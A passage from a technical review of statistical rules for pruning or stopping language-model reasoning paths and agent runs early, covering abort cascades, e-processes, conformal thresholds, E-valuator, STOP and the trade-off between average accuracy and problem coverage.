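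A futility boundary is binding if the trial must stop whenever the results cross it, and non-binding if the committee may decide to continue. Stopping for futility ends some trials of useless treatments that would otherwise have reached significance by luck, which lowers the type I error rate below its limit. With a binding boundary, statisticians can therefore make the final test slightly easier to pass without exceeding that limit, so the trial needs fewer patients. In Rufibach and Wolbers's example, the maximum is 401 events with a binding boundary and 408 with a non-binding one.

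The easier test is valid only if the trial actually stops. If a trial crosses a binding boundary and continues anyway, the FDA will probably treat it as having failed, whatever the final result. The small benefit is rarely worth that risk. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft prepared with regulators from other countries, generally recommends non-binding boundaries. However, *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* (Schüler, Kieser and Rauch, 2017) points out that nobody can calculate exactly how often a non-binding rule will stop good trials, because that depends on how often the committee follows it.

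An automatic pruning rule is effectively binding, so its designer can measure its losses precisely. The limit on those losses would also hold under some departures from the rule. If an operator lets a path continue after its score has crossed the threshold, the false-prune rate cannot rise. But extra pruning breaks the limit. If a system follows a 5% budget but also deletes low-scoring paths whenever the chip's memory fills up, any correct paths among those deletions are lost in addition to the 5%, and more of them will be lost when the chip is busier.

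A designer who assumes that pruning removes most wrong paths might loosen the test for accepting a final answer. If the system later stops pruning, for example because computing time has become cheap, more wrong answers will reach the looser test.

### A spending scheme for agents

Ruan and colleagues use probes to predict from an agent's activations whether it will fail. They choose the spending schedule by search instead of by formula. Their "abort cascade" has a gate after each of the first six rounds of a run. A gate stops the run if the probe's failure score exceeds a threshold. Each gate has its own recall budget, the minimum share of successful runs it must let through.

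The share of successful runs that survive a series of gates depends on each gate's error budget and on how much the gates' rejections overlap. Suppose two gates each pass 98% of successful runs. If both reject the same 2%, then 98% survive, but if they reject different runs, only 96% do. With six such gates, between 88% and 98% survive. A designer could assume no overlap and keep the sum of the separate losses within the total budget, but the gates would then usually abandon fewer runs than the budget allows.

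Ruan and colleagues therefore measure the gates' joint effect. They use 20% of the tasks to set thresholds, another 20% to choose the budgets and the remaining 60% for testing. Each gate's budget can be 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% switches the gate off. Six gates give 6⁶, or 46,656, combinations. For each combination, they set the thresholds, simulate the cascade on the second group of tasks, and record how many successes survive and how many tokens the cascade saves. They pick the combination that saves the most tokens among those that exceed the overall recall target by at least two percentage points. If none qualifies, the system stops no runs.

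To set a threshold, they use a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the pass rate, which allows for the possibility that a small sample was lucky. If 59 successful runs all pass a gate, the bound is 95%, because if the true pass rate were below 95%, all 59 would pass less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). The gate uses the strictest threshold whose bound still meets its budget.

This makes each gate cautious. In a test with one gate after the first round and a 95% target, an average of 96.6% to 97.7% of successes survived, depending on the model. A simpler method, which sets the threshold directly from the ranked scores, saved more tokens but missed the target for two of the three models.

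Ruan and colleagues compared the cascade with two simpler ways of allocating the budget. The single-gate version uses the whole budget at one round, which the search chooses. The uniform version gives all six gates the same budget. The table shows the average percentage of generated tokens saved.

| Task and model | Uniform, 90% recall | Single gate, 90% | Cascade, 90% | Single gate, 95% | Cascade, 95% |
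|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.3 | 40.1 | 60.2 | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4 | 22.0 | 34.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 5.9 | 29.9 | 47.3 | 14.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 19.2 | 35.9 | 8.0 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 2.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 8.3 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 41.5 |

At 95% recall, the uniform version saved nothing in any of the six cases. The cascade's advantage over a single gate was largest on WebShop with the two smaller models, where the probes became accurate only after the first round or two. Ruan and colleagues explain that the cascade can reserve its budget until a signal appears and then spread it over several rounds, while a single gate must use its budget in one round. A standard spending function would also spread the budget, but it would ignore when the probe becomes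 informative.

The uniform version's results might have been better with more data. The threshold-setting group contained only about 160 runs, including failures. A gate with a budget of 98% needs at least 149 successful runs before its bound can reach that level, and one with a budget of 99% needs 299. For the uniform version, there were therefore almost no workable settings between six gates at 95% or less and no gates.

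The cascade's average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its target in every case, but recall varied with how the tasks were divided. Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random divisions. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft with a 95% target, recall fell below the target in 10 of the 20 divisions when the search used no safety margin, but in only one with the two-point margin. The margin reduced the savings by about ten percentage points.

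In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the cascade saved much less. With a recall target of 95%, it saved 10.7% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B, with an average recall of 94.3%. For Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, it saved 2.4%. There were too few successes to justify strict thresholds, so the gates let almost every attempt continue. On hard tasks, the method preserves rare successes mainly by stopping few attempts, so it saves few tokens.

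Whether 90% or 95% is the better target depends on how the saved tokens are used. In the best TextCraft case, the 90% version kept 90% of the successes using 40% of the tokens, or about 2.3 times as many successes per token as running every attempt to the end. The 95% version achieved about 1.7 times as many. The 90% target looks better by this measure, but that advantage holds only if new attempts succeed as often as the old ones and the lost successes do not come from tasks the agent rarely solves. Ruan and colleagues did not test using the saved tokens for new attempts.

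### How many successes a guarantee requires

The safety margin makes losses above the target less likely but does not guarantee a limit. For that, Ruan and colleagues propose freezing the chosen cascade and testing it once on new runs. Because the cascade no longer changes, the number of combinations tried during the search does not affect the guarantee. They calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of successful runs that survive all six gates, and use the cascade only if the bound meets the target.

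The best possible result is that all n successful runs survive, which would happen with probability ρⁿ if the true recall were ρ. This result rules out a recall below ρ with 95% confidence only if ρⁿ is at most 5%, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln ρ.

| Recall to certify | Minimum number of successful runs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

A better probe does not reduce these numbers. Even a cascade that never stops a run cannot be certified at 99% recall with 298 successes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often it is checked. Using one avoids fixing the number of checks in advance, but still requires enough successes.

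The minimum is also optimistic, because a single lost success makes the test fail. A cascade with a true recall of 99.5% would keep all 299 successes only about 22% of the time. If the test allows one loss, certifying 99% recall requires 473 successes. Only successful runs count towards these totals, so reaching 299 would take about 1,350 attempts at the success rate of Qwen3-1.7B in ALFWorld, and about 30,000 at a success rate of 1%.

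The calculation also assumes that the successes are independent. Ruan and colleagues ran each TextCraft task eight times, and several successes on one task provide less evidence than the same number on different tasks, because scoring errors on the same task can be correlated. A certificate based on 299 successes from 40 tasks could therefore greatly overstate the confidence that the data justify. A designer could instead collect one success from each of 299 tasks, but this would require many more tasks, especially if the agent seldom succeeds. The certificate would also hold only for new tasks of the same kind. Ruan and colleagues advise refreshing the probes, thresholds and overall limit with new labelled runs whenever the mix of tasks changes.

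## Pruning rules with a proved limit on lost successes

Ruan and colleagues fix the number of gates in advance, and the gates cover only the first six rounds of a run. A reasoning path may take three steps or several hundred, and its length isn't known at the start. An e-process, which is a running measure of evidence, lets a system check the path after every step, however long it runs, without exceeding its error limit.

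### Multiplying likelihood ratios

As before, we test the hypothesis that the path will succeed. Suppose its first score is twice as common among paths that fail as among paths that succeed, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Among paths with that first score, the second score is three times as common in failures as in successes. Among paths with both of those scores, the third is four times as common in failures. The running product of these ratios goes from 2 to 6 to 24.

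To limit the false-prune rate to 5%, the system prunes when the product reaches 1/0.05, or 20, so it stops this path at the third check. If the third score had instead been twice as common among successes as among failures, its ratio would have been 1/2, the product would have fallen to 3, and the path would have continued.

In symbols, the product after t checks is

M(t) = p₀(S₁, …, S(t)) / p₁(S₁, …, S(t)),

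where S₁ to S(t) are the scores so far, p₁ is their probability among paths that succeed and p₀ is their probability among paths that fail. Each new ratio takes the earlier scores into account, so the scores don't have to be independent.

Pruning a path when its product reaches 20 removes, on average, at most 50 of every 1,000 paths that would succeed. Suppose 1,000 such paths each start with a product of 1. Among them, a given score occurs with probability p₁ and multiplies the product by p₀/p₁, so it contributes p₁ × p₀/p₁ = p₀ to the average. The values of p₀ for all possible scores add up to 1, so the average product stays at 1 and the total stays at 1,000 on average, however many checks there are. This remains true if the system freezes each product when it reaches 20. Each frozen path then accounts for at least 20 of the total, so on average at most 50 can be pruned.

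This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If a measure starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average while the hypothesis is true, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) explains this with a gambler who starts with $1 and makes a series of bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, so reaching $20 is strong evidence that the hypothesis is false.

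The product also has a simple relation to the chance of success. It equals the factor by which the odds of failure have risen since the path began. With a 5% limit, the system prunes when those odds are 20 times their starting value:

| Share of all paths that succeed | Chance of success at which the system prunes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 0.55% |

The rarer successes are, the lower a path's estimated chance of success must be before the system may stop it. These are the thresholds at which the stochastic curtailment bound for reasoning paths equals 5%.

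### The price of unlimited checks

Ville's inequality allows for an unlimited number of checks, so it is stricter than necessary when there are only a few. Sokolova and Sokolov measured the effect of this strictness in simulated trials with up to 200 patients per group, where 45% of treated patients and 30% of control patients responded. With 20 checks, an e-process detected the benefit in 72.3% of trials, compared with 86.1% for an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary tuned to those 20 checks. When the treatment was useless, the e-process gave a false positive in 1.2% of trials, about half the 2.5% allowed.

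When the simulated trials were checked after every pair of patients, the result reversed. The e-process detected the benefit in 75% of trials and the O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary in only 10%. Sokolova and Sokolov attribute this to the stricter boundary that frequent checks require, but that is doubtful because, in theory, continuous monitoring raises the final cutoff only from about 2.15 to 2.24, which should leave power above 80%. The boundary's false-positive rate was also above the allowed level, at 4.3%. A more likely cause is that the test statistic is unreliable when each group has only one or two patients. The main advantage of an e-process is therefore that nobody has to plan the checks, and the 10% figure is weak evidence that it detects real benefits more often.

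Sokolova and Sokolov also reverse the hypothesis to test for futility, the closest equivalent in a trial to pruning a path. They use a reciprocal e-process to bet against the claim that the treatment raises the response rate by at least a worthwhile amount, such as 10 percentage points. With a bet size of 0.5, each pair of patients multiplies the e-process by 1.55 if only the control patient responds, by 0.55 if only the treated patient responds, and by 1.05 if both or neither respond. If the treatment adds exactly 10 points, these factors average 1. Stopping when the e-process reaches 10 therefore ends at most 10% of trials of a worthwhile treatment, no matter when the committee checks the results.

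In simulated trials of a treatment that added only three points, the reciprocal e-process signaled futility 53.5% of the time, typically after about 108 pairs. The alternative rule stopped a trial when a confidence interval that stays valid under repeated looks excluded a 10-point benefit, which happened in 14.2% of trials. Some of the gap arises because the reciprocal e-process had a 10% error limit, which is looser than the interval's 95% confidence level.

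### E-valuator: learning the ratio from labelled paths

A trial statistician can calculate the size of each bet from patients' outcomes, but a half-finished reasoning path has only scores, and nobody knows in advance how common each score is among successes and failures. Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator to estimate these frequencies from finished paths that someone has marked right or wrong. It works with any scorer and doesn't need access to the model's internals.

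E-valuator first divides the labelled paths into two groups. On the first group, it trains a simple classifier for each step to predict success from all the scores so far. It then converts the prediction f into a likelihood ratio:

M = (1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of labelled paths that succeeded. If half of them succeeded and the classifier gives a path a 4% chance, the ratio is 0.96/0.04 = 24, and a 5% limit would prune the path. With the true ratios, no other e-process would grow faster, on average, on paths that are going to fail.

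E-valuator can use two thresholds. The simpler one, 1/α, comes from Ville's inequality. Its proof requires the true likelihood ratios, but the classifier only estimates them.

The other threshold comes from the second group of labelled paths. E-valuator records the highest ratio each successful path in that group reached at any step, then sets the threshold near the top of those values. With 100 successful paths, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the threshold is the second-highest value. That limit and confidence level require at least 59 successful paths, the same minimum as for certifying the cascade of Ruan and colleagues at 95% recall. The guarantee covers repeated checks because a path is pruned at some point only if its highest value crosses the threshold. It holds even if the learned ratios are poor, although the rule will catch fewer failures.

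Sadhuka and colleagues compared both thresholds with the recalibrated scorer described earlier, which does not keep to its limit. On HotpotQA with a 50% limit, the results were:

| Rule | Successful paths stopped | Failing paths stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated scorer | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, threshold from labelled successes | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, threshold 1/α | 21% | 62% |

A 50% limit is loose, and few designers would accept losing 48% of their successful paths. The 1/α threshold stopped far fewer successful paths than the limit allowed because the paths were short, averaging 4.7 steps. On the medical question set MedQA, where paths averaged 2.4 steps, the threshold stopped only 4.5% of successful paths under the same limit.

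The two thresholds gave similar results on human chess games, which often lasted more than 50 moves, but 1/α exceeded its limit on lost successes at strict settings. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned ratios over long games. They generally recommend the threshold set from labelled successes, but suggest that 1/α may be preferable if an agent could run indefinitely. However, errors in the ratios seem most likely to break the guarantee for 1/α in such long runs.

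### Is the saving worth the lost answers?

On MATH, accuracy was 58% when every path ran to the end. With E-valuator, the model used 81% of the tokens that full runs used and accuracy was 50%, so the system kept 86% of its correct answers.

Attempting a random 81% of the questions and skipping the rest would use about as many tokens as E-valuator and give an accuracy of 47%, so E-valuator gains only three percentage points over random skipping. The raw and recalibrated scorers did worse than random skipping. They needed more than 95% of the tokens to reach 50% accuracy, while attempting a random 95% of the questions would give 55%.

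The value of stopping early depends on how the saved tokens are used. If similar new questions keep arriving, E-valuator produces about 6% more correct answers per token. If the set of questions is fixed, the system has to recover eight correct answers per 100 questions by retrying the ones it stopped. The saved tokens are enough for about 19 full attempts per 100 questions, so at least 42% of the retries would have to succeed. That seems demanding, because the stopped questions are probably harder than average. Sadhuka and colleagues did not test retries, and they warn that restarting paths may break the assumptions behind the guarantee.

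A rule can lose few successes without a proved limit. In *BAGEN* (2026), an agent estimates at every turn whether it can still complete its task, and the system ends the run if the estimate is "impossible". This saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but had a false-abort rate of 6.6%, compared with 2.2% for Opus. Nothing guarantees that losses would be as small on other tasks, but a developer could obtain a limit by keeping the rule unchanged and testing it on enough new successful runs, as Ruan and colleagues propose for their cascade.

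### Conformal stopping on the highest score

Taking the highest value over a path works with any score, not only a likelihood ratio. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a much simpler signal, the frequency of phrases such as "impossible to determine". They built a list of 102 phrases by comparing how four models reasoned about answerable mathematics problems and about versions of those problems with necessary information removed. They aim to stop a model from reasoning at length about a question that has no answer.

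Every 250 tokens, the system calculates the frequency of these phrases by dividing their number by the length of the prefix. To set the threshold, Xie and colleagues run the model on well-posed questions, which contain enough information to answer, and record the highest frequency in each path. With 99 paths and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of the 99 values. If a new path comes from the same source, its highest value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction.

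The method needs only 19 calibration paths for a 5% limit, but its guarantee is weaker than E-valuator's because the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might draw. With 19 paths, the threshold is the highest value among them, and about 38% of such sets (0.95¹⁹) would give a threshold that stops more than 5% of new paths. E-valuator's threshold from labelled successes keeps the chance of drawing such a set below a level the designer chooses.

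Xie and colleagues' limit also differs in that it applies to all paths on well-posed questions, whether right or wrong. If 20% of those paths are correct, a rule that stops 5% of all paths could stop up to a quarter of the correct ones. If 5% are correct, it could stop every correct path and stay within the limit. Setting the threshold using only correct paths would limit the false-prune rate instead, but someone would have to label the answers.

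Xie and colleagues also propose a second rule that stops a path when uncertain phrases arrive faster than usual. The rule treats the gaps between these phrases as independent and relies on a normal approximation, so they describe it as a practical approximation without an exact guarantee.

### Limits on answering too early

Several newer methods use e-processes to decide when a model should stop reasoning and answer from the reasoning prefix. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines early stopping this way. The main error in this setting is answering too soon.

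Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, limit the chance of stopping before the model has gathered enough information. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use two e-processes, one to answer early and one to give up on the path. The limits of the various methods cover different errors:

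| Method | Error that the limit covers |
|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, with certificate | Stopping a run that would succeed |
| E-valuator, threshold from labelled successes | Stopping a path that would succeed |
| E-valuator, threshold 1/α | The same, if the likelihood ratios are exact |
| Xie and colleagues, conformal rule | Stopping a path on a well-posed question, right or wrong |
| Shihab and colleagues | Answering before enough information has accumulated |
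| Lee and colleagues | Answering or giving up when the signal has no real trend |

Shihab and colleagues compare the probability the model gives each token with the probability a deliberately weakened version gives it. The system stops when the full model's accumulated advantage is large enough. To test the limit, they count a stop as premature if the answer at that point differs from the one the model gives after running to the end, or if the text breaks off mid-sentence. A wrong answer therefore doesn't make a stop premature if the model would have kept that answer.

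On grade-school mathematics problems with a 10% limit on premature stops, 8.3% of stops were premature, but only 76.8% of the answers were correct. When the estimated variance was not inflated as a safety margin, 12.4% of stops were premature, which exceeded the limit. Across the benchmarks, 13.2–22.7% of stopped outputs were wrong. Adding a separate check of the answer reduced this to 10.9%.

Lee and colleagues' method is attractive because it requires no labelled paths. After each paragraph of reasoning, the system obtains the model's current answer and counts how many times in a row it has stayed the same. Evidence for answering grows when this count rises above its recent trend, and evidence for giving up grows when it falls. The system answers or gives up once the evidence for that action reaches 1/α.

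The decision to give up resembles pruning, but the guarantee does not limit lost successes because it holds only if stability has no systematic downward trend. When the model drops a wrong approach and finds the right one, stability may trend downward for a while. This would violate the assumption, so α does not limit the chance of abandoning such a path.

When a system decides to answer early, the rate of harmful errors can be far above α. Lee and colleagues measured how often the system stopped early with a wrong answer on paths that would have ended correctly if left to run. At α = 0.1, this happened on an average of 36.3% of those paths across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with a range of 18.7% to 60.8%. At α = 0.01, the average was still 19.2%.

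They also give a looser bound for signals that do drift, which is α times a constant. For the decision to answer, they measured constants between 158 and 1,118. Even at α = 0.01, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information.

The method can still be useful in practice. With at most half of the usual tokens, it averaged 57.4% accuracy. A rival method that used 50 labelled examples reached at best 44.1% when it could also give up on paths, and 54.5% when it could only answer early. Full reasoning reached 72.6%. A designer who wants a limit on wrong answers would have to add a step that uses labelled data, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

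### What the guarantees assume

A limit learned from labelled paths applies only to new paths of the same kind. If the labelled paths come from easier problems, correct paths on harder problems may score lower and be pruned more often. The sample also has to be large enough. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled paths were sufficient on MATH, but with only 50 the false-prune rate sometimes exceeded its limit. Xie and colleagues tested their rules on questions unlike those used to set the thresholds. Good results in such tests are encouraging, but the proof does not cover questions that differ in this way.

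The labels must also be right. Suppose an automatic checker marks 5% of correct paths as wrong, perhaps because their answers have an unexpected format. Those paths are missing from the successes used to set the threshold, so the rule could prune all of them. A nominal limit of 5% would then allow the rule to prune up to 9.75% of correct paths. If the checker instead marks some failed paths as successes, their low scores will usually make the rule prune fewer paths and save less computation.

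The guarantees hold only if the model, its instructions, the scorer and the maximum path length stay the same. A new version of the model may express more doubt in its correct paths, or recover more often from a poor start, and the old thresholds would not allow for either. Changing how the system runs its paths can also make the thresholds unreliable. For example, if it starts new branches from high-scoring prefixes, the resulting paths differ from the independent ones used to set the thresholds. The guarantees also don't cover systems that keep a fixed number of paths, whatever their scores.

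Finally, each limit applies to all successes taken together. A 5% limit allows the system to lose every success of a kind that makes up 5% of the total, or a quarter of the successes of a kind that makes up 20%. An e-process doesn't prevent this, because its proof depends only on the distribution of scores across all successful paths. To protect a particular kind of path, a designer needs a separate limit for it and enough labelled successes of that kind to set the limit.

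## What pruning does to accuracy and to the range of problems solved

Pruning can make the surviving paths more accurate on average and still reduce coverage, because it removes every correct path for some problems. A limit on how many correct paths are pruned therefore doesn't determine how many problems a system will solve.

### How the average can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a system starts 64 paths on each of two problems and a scorer keeps eight per problem. Without pruning, 32 paths would end correctly on the easier problem and only two on the harder one.

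| | All 64 finished | Eight kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct paths, easier problem | 32 of 64 | 7 of 8 |
| Correct paths, harder problem | 2 of 64 | 0 of 8 |
| Average accuracy | 27% | 44% |
| Problems with a correct path | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Average accuracy rises by 17 points because the scorer does well where correct paths are common. A vote would probably miss the harder problem with or without pruning, so its accuracy would not change. But a system that can check its answers would solve both problems without pruning and only one with it.

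Pruning only removes paths, so coverage can never exceed that of the full set. To judge the scorer itself, a researcher has to compare its selection with a random selection of the same number of paths. In this example, eight random paths would include a correct one for the harder problem only 24% of the time, so most of the loss comes from finishing eight paths instead of 64.

Few studies report both average accuracy and coverage. *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han et al., 2026) reports both for programming problems. *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning* (Salmani, Javanmard et al., 2026) measures coverage directly.

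| Study | Main measure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Average accuracy of surviving paths | All 64 paths |
| Sun and colleagues | Reward scores and preference ratings | Best-of-N |
| Yu and colleagues | Coverage | The same number of independent paths |
| Salmani and colleagues | Coverage | The same number of random paths |
| Park and colleagues | Accuracy of the vote; for code, average accuracy and coverage | All 32 paths |

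### STOP: a higher average, with coverage unreported

Bi and colleagues call their trained module STOP, for "Super Token for Pruning". They tested it on four models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using four mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In each test, the system cut 64 prefixes to eight at 2,048 tokens.

Pruning raised the average accuracy of the surviving paths above the unpruned average in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was 2 to 8 points in mathematics and 6 to 15 in science, while token use fell by 48–81%. Random pruning would not change average accuracy in the long run, so a consistent gain has to come from the scorer.

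Other signals often failed this test. Average accuracy fell below the unpruned figure in 11 of 20 combinations with text similarity, 8 of 16 with an external judge and 6 of 20 with token confidence. The results for the largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the 2025 HMMT competition show the contrast most clearly:

| Signal | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 48.1% | – |
| Text similarity | 45.8% | 74% |
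| External judge | 45.4% | 63% |
| Token confidence | 46.3% | 75% |
| External judge, retrained on STOP's data | 48.8% | 63% |
| STOP | 52.9% | 76% |

Each pruned figure is based on 240 answers, eight survivors for each of 30 problems. Random pruning would leave about 115 correct answers on average. STOP left 127, and the three signals below the baseline left 109 to 111. Random pruning could easily fall about four to six answers below its average, so these three signals were probably no better than chance, but the data do not show that they were worse.

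Training data explains part of STOP's advantage. With the smallest model on AIME 2024, retraining raised the external judge's result from 32.5% to 37.5%, close to STOP's 37.9%. On HMMT with GPT-OSS-20B, retraining closed less than half of the gap between the judge and STOP. Bi and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states contain information about a path that is missing from the path's text.

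STOP also improved final answers when the computing budget was fixed. With GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 84% to nearly 90%. In AIMO3, a competition that allows five hours on one chip for 50 problems, a larger model with access to tools scored 39 without pruning. It scored 42 when STOP cut 24 paths to eight, and 43 when STOP cut 16 to eight.

Bi and colleagues give no coverage figures, but their averages show how many correct paths pruning removed. On AIME 2024, the smallest model produced about 19 correct paths per problem without pruning (30.1% of 64), and about three remained with STOP (37.9% of eight). The false-prune rate was therefore about 84%, compared with 87.5% for random pruning. Much of this loss was unavoidable because the system kept only eight paths.

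Losing 16 of 19 correct paths does no harm if the remaining three solve the same problem. The averages don't show how often a problem lost its only correct path. STOP may be weakest on problems with only one correct path, because its training data left out the hardest problems.

### How many paths to keep when solutions are long

The rule that Bi and colleagues fitted for the share of prefixes to keep, γ, is

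1/γ = 11,700 × C^0.46 × P^0.40 / T^4.55.

C is the total token budget, P is the length of the prefix and T is the typical length of a full path, all in units of 1,024 tokens. The share of paths to keep falls as C or P increases, but it depends far more on T. If T doubles and nothing else changes, the share grows by a factor of about 23.

With a prefix of 2,048 tokens and a budget of 158,000, the share rises from about 10% for paths of 8,650 tokens to 100% for paths of about 14,200 tokens. Many reasoning models produce longer paths than this on competition problems, so under the rule their paths should not be pruned at 2,048 tokens unless the budget is much larger.

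The exact exponent is not very reliable because it comes from one small model on two benchmarks, AIME and GPQA, which differ in subject and answer format as well as length. STOP also raised average accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model whose AIME 2024 paths averaged about 21,000 tokens, even though it kept only one path in eight. This result does not contradict the rule, which concerns the best accuracy at a given budget, but it shows that the early part of a long path can contain useful information.

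### Speculative rejection: higher reward, unknown correctness

Sun and colleagues evaluated speculative rejection on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which most responses are not simply right or wrong. With one pairing of language model and reward model, the method used one chip to reach a reward score that best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 chips to match.

GPT-4-Turbo also compared the responses from both methods with those of best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66% of these comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%. Best-of-3,840 did better for Mistral-7B, at 76% against 69%, but speculative rejection did better for Llama-3-8B, at 74% against 59%.

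The tests used only 100 prompts, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but the results suggest that early rejection can preserve the general quality of responses. The tests don't show whether it preserves rare correct answers, because Sun and colleagues did not measure correctness. They note that reward models usually learn from complete responses and that early scores predict final ones better for some prompts than for others.

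### Guided search overtaken by independent attempts

Yu and colleagues provide the main evidence that pruning can reduce the range of problems solved. They trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). At each step, beam search expanded each surviving prefix into eight candidates and kept the best, as scored by either an outcome value model or a process reward model. They compared the coverage of beam search with that of the same number of independent paths.

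Search was clearly better than independent sampling when each method produced a single finished path. On GSM8K with a process reward model, search led by more than 20 points at one path, but sampling had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 paths, and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH with an outcome value model, sampling caught up at four paths and led by about 20 points at 32.

The gap was larger on harder problems. The table shows the coverage of search minus the coverage of independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems. For each of the last two rows, the training data for the model and the scorer excluded problems at that row's difficulty level.

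| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 path | Outcome value model, 32 paths | Process reward model, 1 path | Process reward model, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
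| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favors search because it counts only finished paths and leaves out the candidates that search generates and then discards. If both methods used the same number of tokens, independent sampling could finish more paths and would probably overtake search sooner.

Most failures with an outcome value model happened because the scorer discarded every valid prefix at some step. Giving the scorer more candidates did not help and sometimes reduced coverage. The failures were concentrated at steps where few candidates were valid.

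Yu and colleagues then selected prefixes partly at random, with probabilities that depended on their scores. At the most random setting, a prefix scored 1 would be only about 11% more likely to survive than one scored 0. Compared with keeping the top scores, this still raised the share of steps that retained a valid prefix by 6 percentage points on MATH and 11 on the unfamiliar problems. They measured this only at individual steps, so it is unclear how many more problems a complete search would have solved.

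The models are old and small by current standards, and the process reward model was trained on noisy data with some step labels missing. Yu and colleagues did not test larger scorers or more training data, either of which might have reduced the losses.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search guided by a process reward model was no more accurate than best-of-N, despite using more computation. The correlation between the reward model's scores and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a path and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The tree search with the best average rank used only the scores of finished paths.

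The problem persists in long reasoning. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Is Not a Race* that beam search with a process reward model did not consistently beat methods without one. They found that the expected quality of steps either declined throughout a path or rose to a peak and then declined. Ending the search at the detected peak outperformed both standard beam search and the methods without a reward model.

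*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports more favourable results with a value model of 1.5 billion parameters, which was trained on complete reasoning paths and used to choose between blocks of text instead of single steps. It successfully guided DeepSeek models of up to 14 billion parameters. However, all of its training paths came from one small model, and according to the paper, the value model's scores may become less reliable as newer models write differently.

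*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains why a reasonable scorer can still choose badly. A search that takes the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a prefix that scored high by luck. Suppose one prefix can still succeed, and its true score exceeds every rival's by two standard deviations of the noise. It ranks first 71% of the time among eight candidates, but only 38% of the time among 64. Extra candidates therefore make the choice worse if nearly all of them are dead ends.

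This calculation assumes the scoring errors are independent. If similar prefixes share an error, a group of them can outrank the correct one, so keeping several top prefixes gives little protection. Joo and Klabjan therefore select a set of prefixes that balances high scores against variety. This improved guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining the scorer, and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

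### Why the best-scored paths fail together

Salmani and colleagues tested this problem in the setting closest to STOP's, with a single check and no branching. Each of eight reasoning models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote 128 prefixes of 4,000 tokens per problem, and the system then finished 1 to 16 of them. The researchers left out problems on which a model's 128 paths were all correct or all wrong, since pruning cannot affect coverage there.

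A linear probe that ranked prefixes by their activations did well when the system kept only one prefix. As the system kept more, the probe's advantage over random pruning shrank, and for some models its coverage fell below that of random pruning. On one problem, the probe's 16 highest-ranked prefixes were close together in activation space and all led to wrong answers, while a random 16 included seven that led to correct answers.

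Giving the probe a larger pool of prefixes to choose from did not reliably help. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, four paths chosen by the probe had lower coverage than four random ones at every pool size tested. The probe's coverage fell from 58.1% with 32 prefixes to 56.4% with 128. Salmani and colleagues suggest that a larger pool contains more extreme prefixes for the probe to pick.

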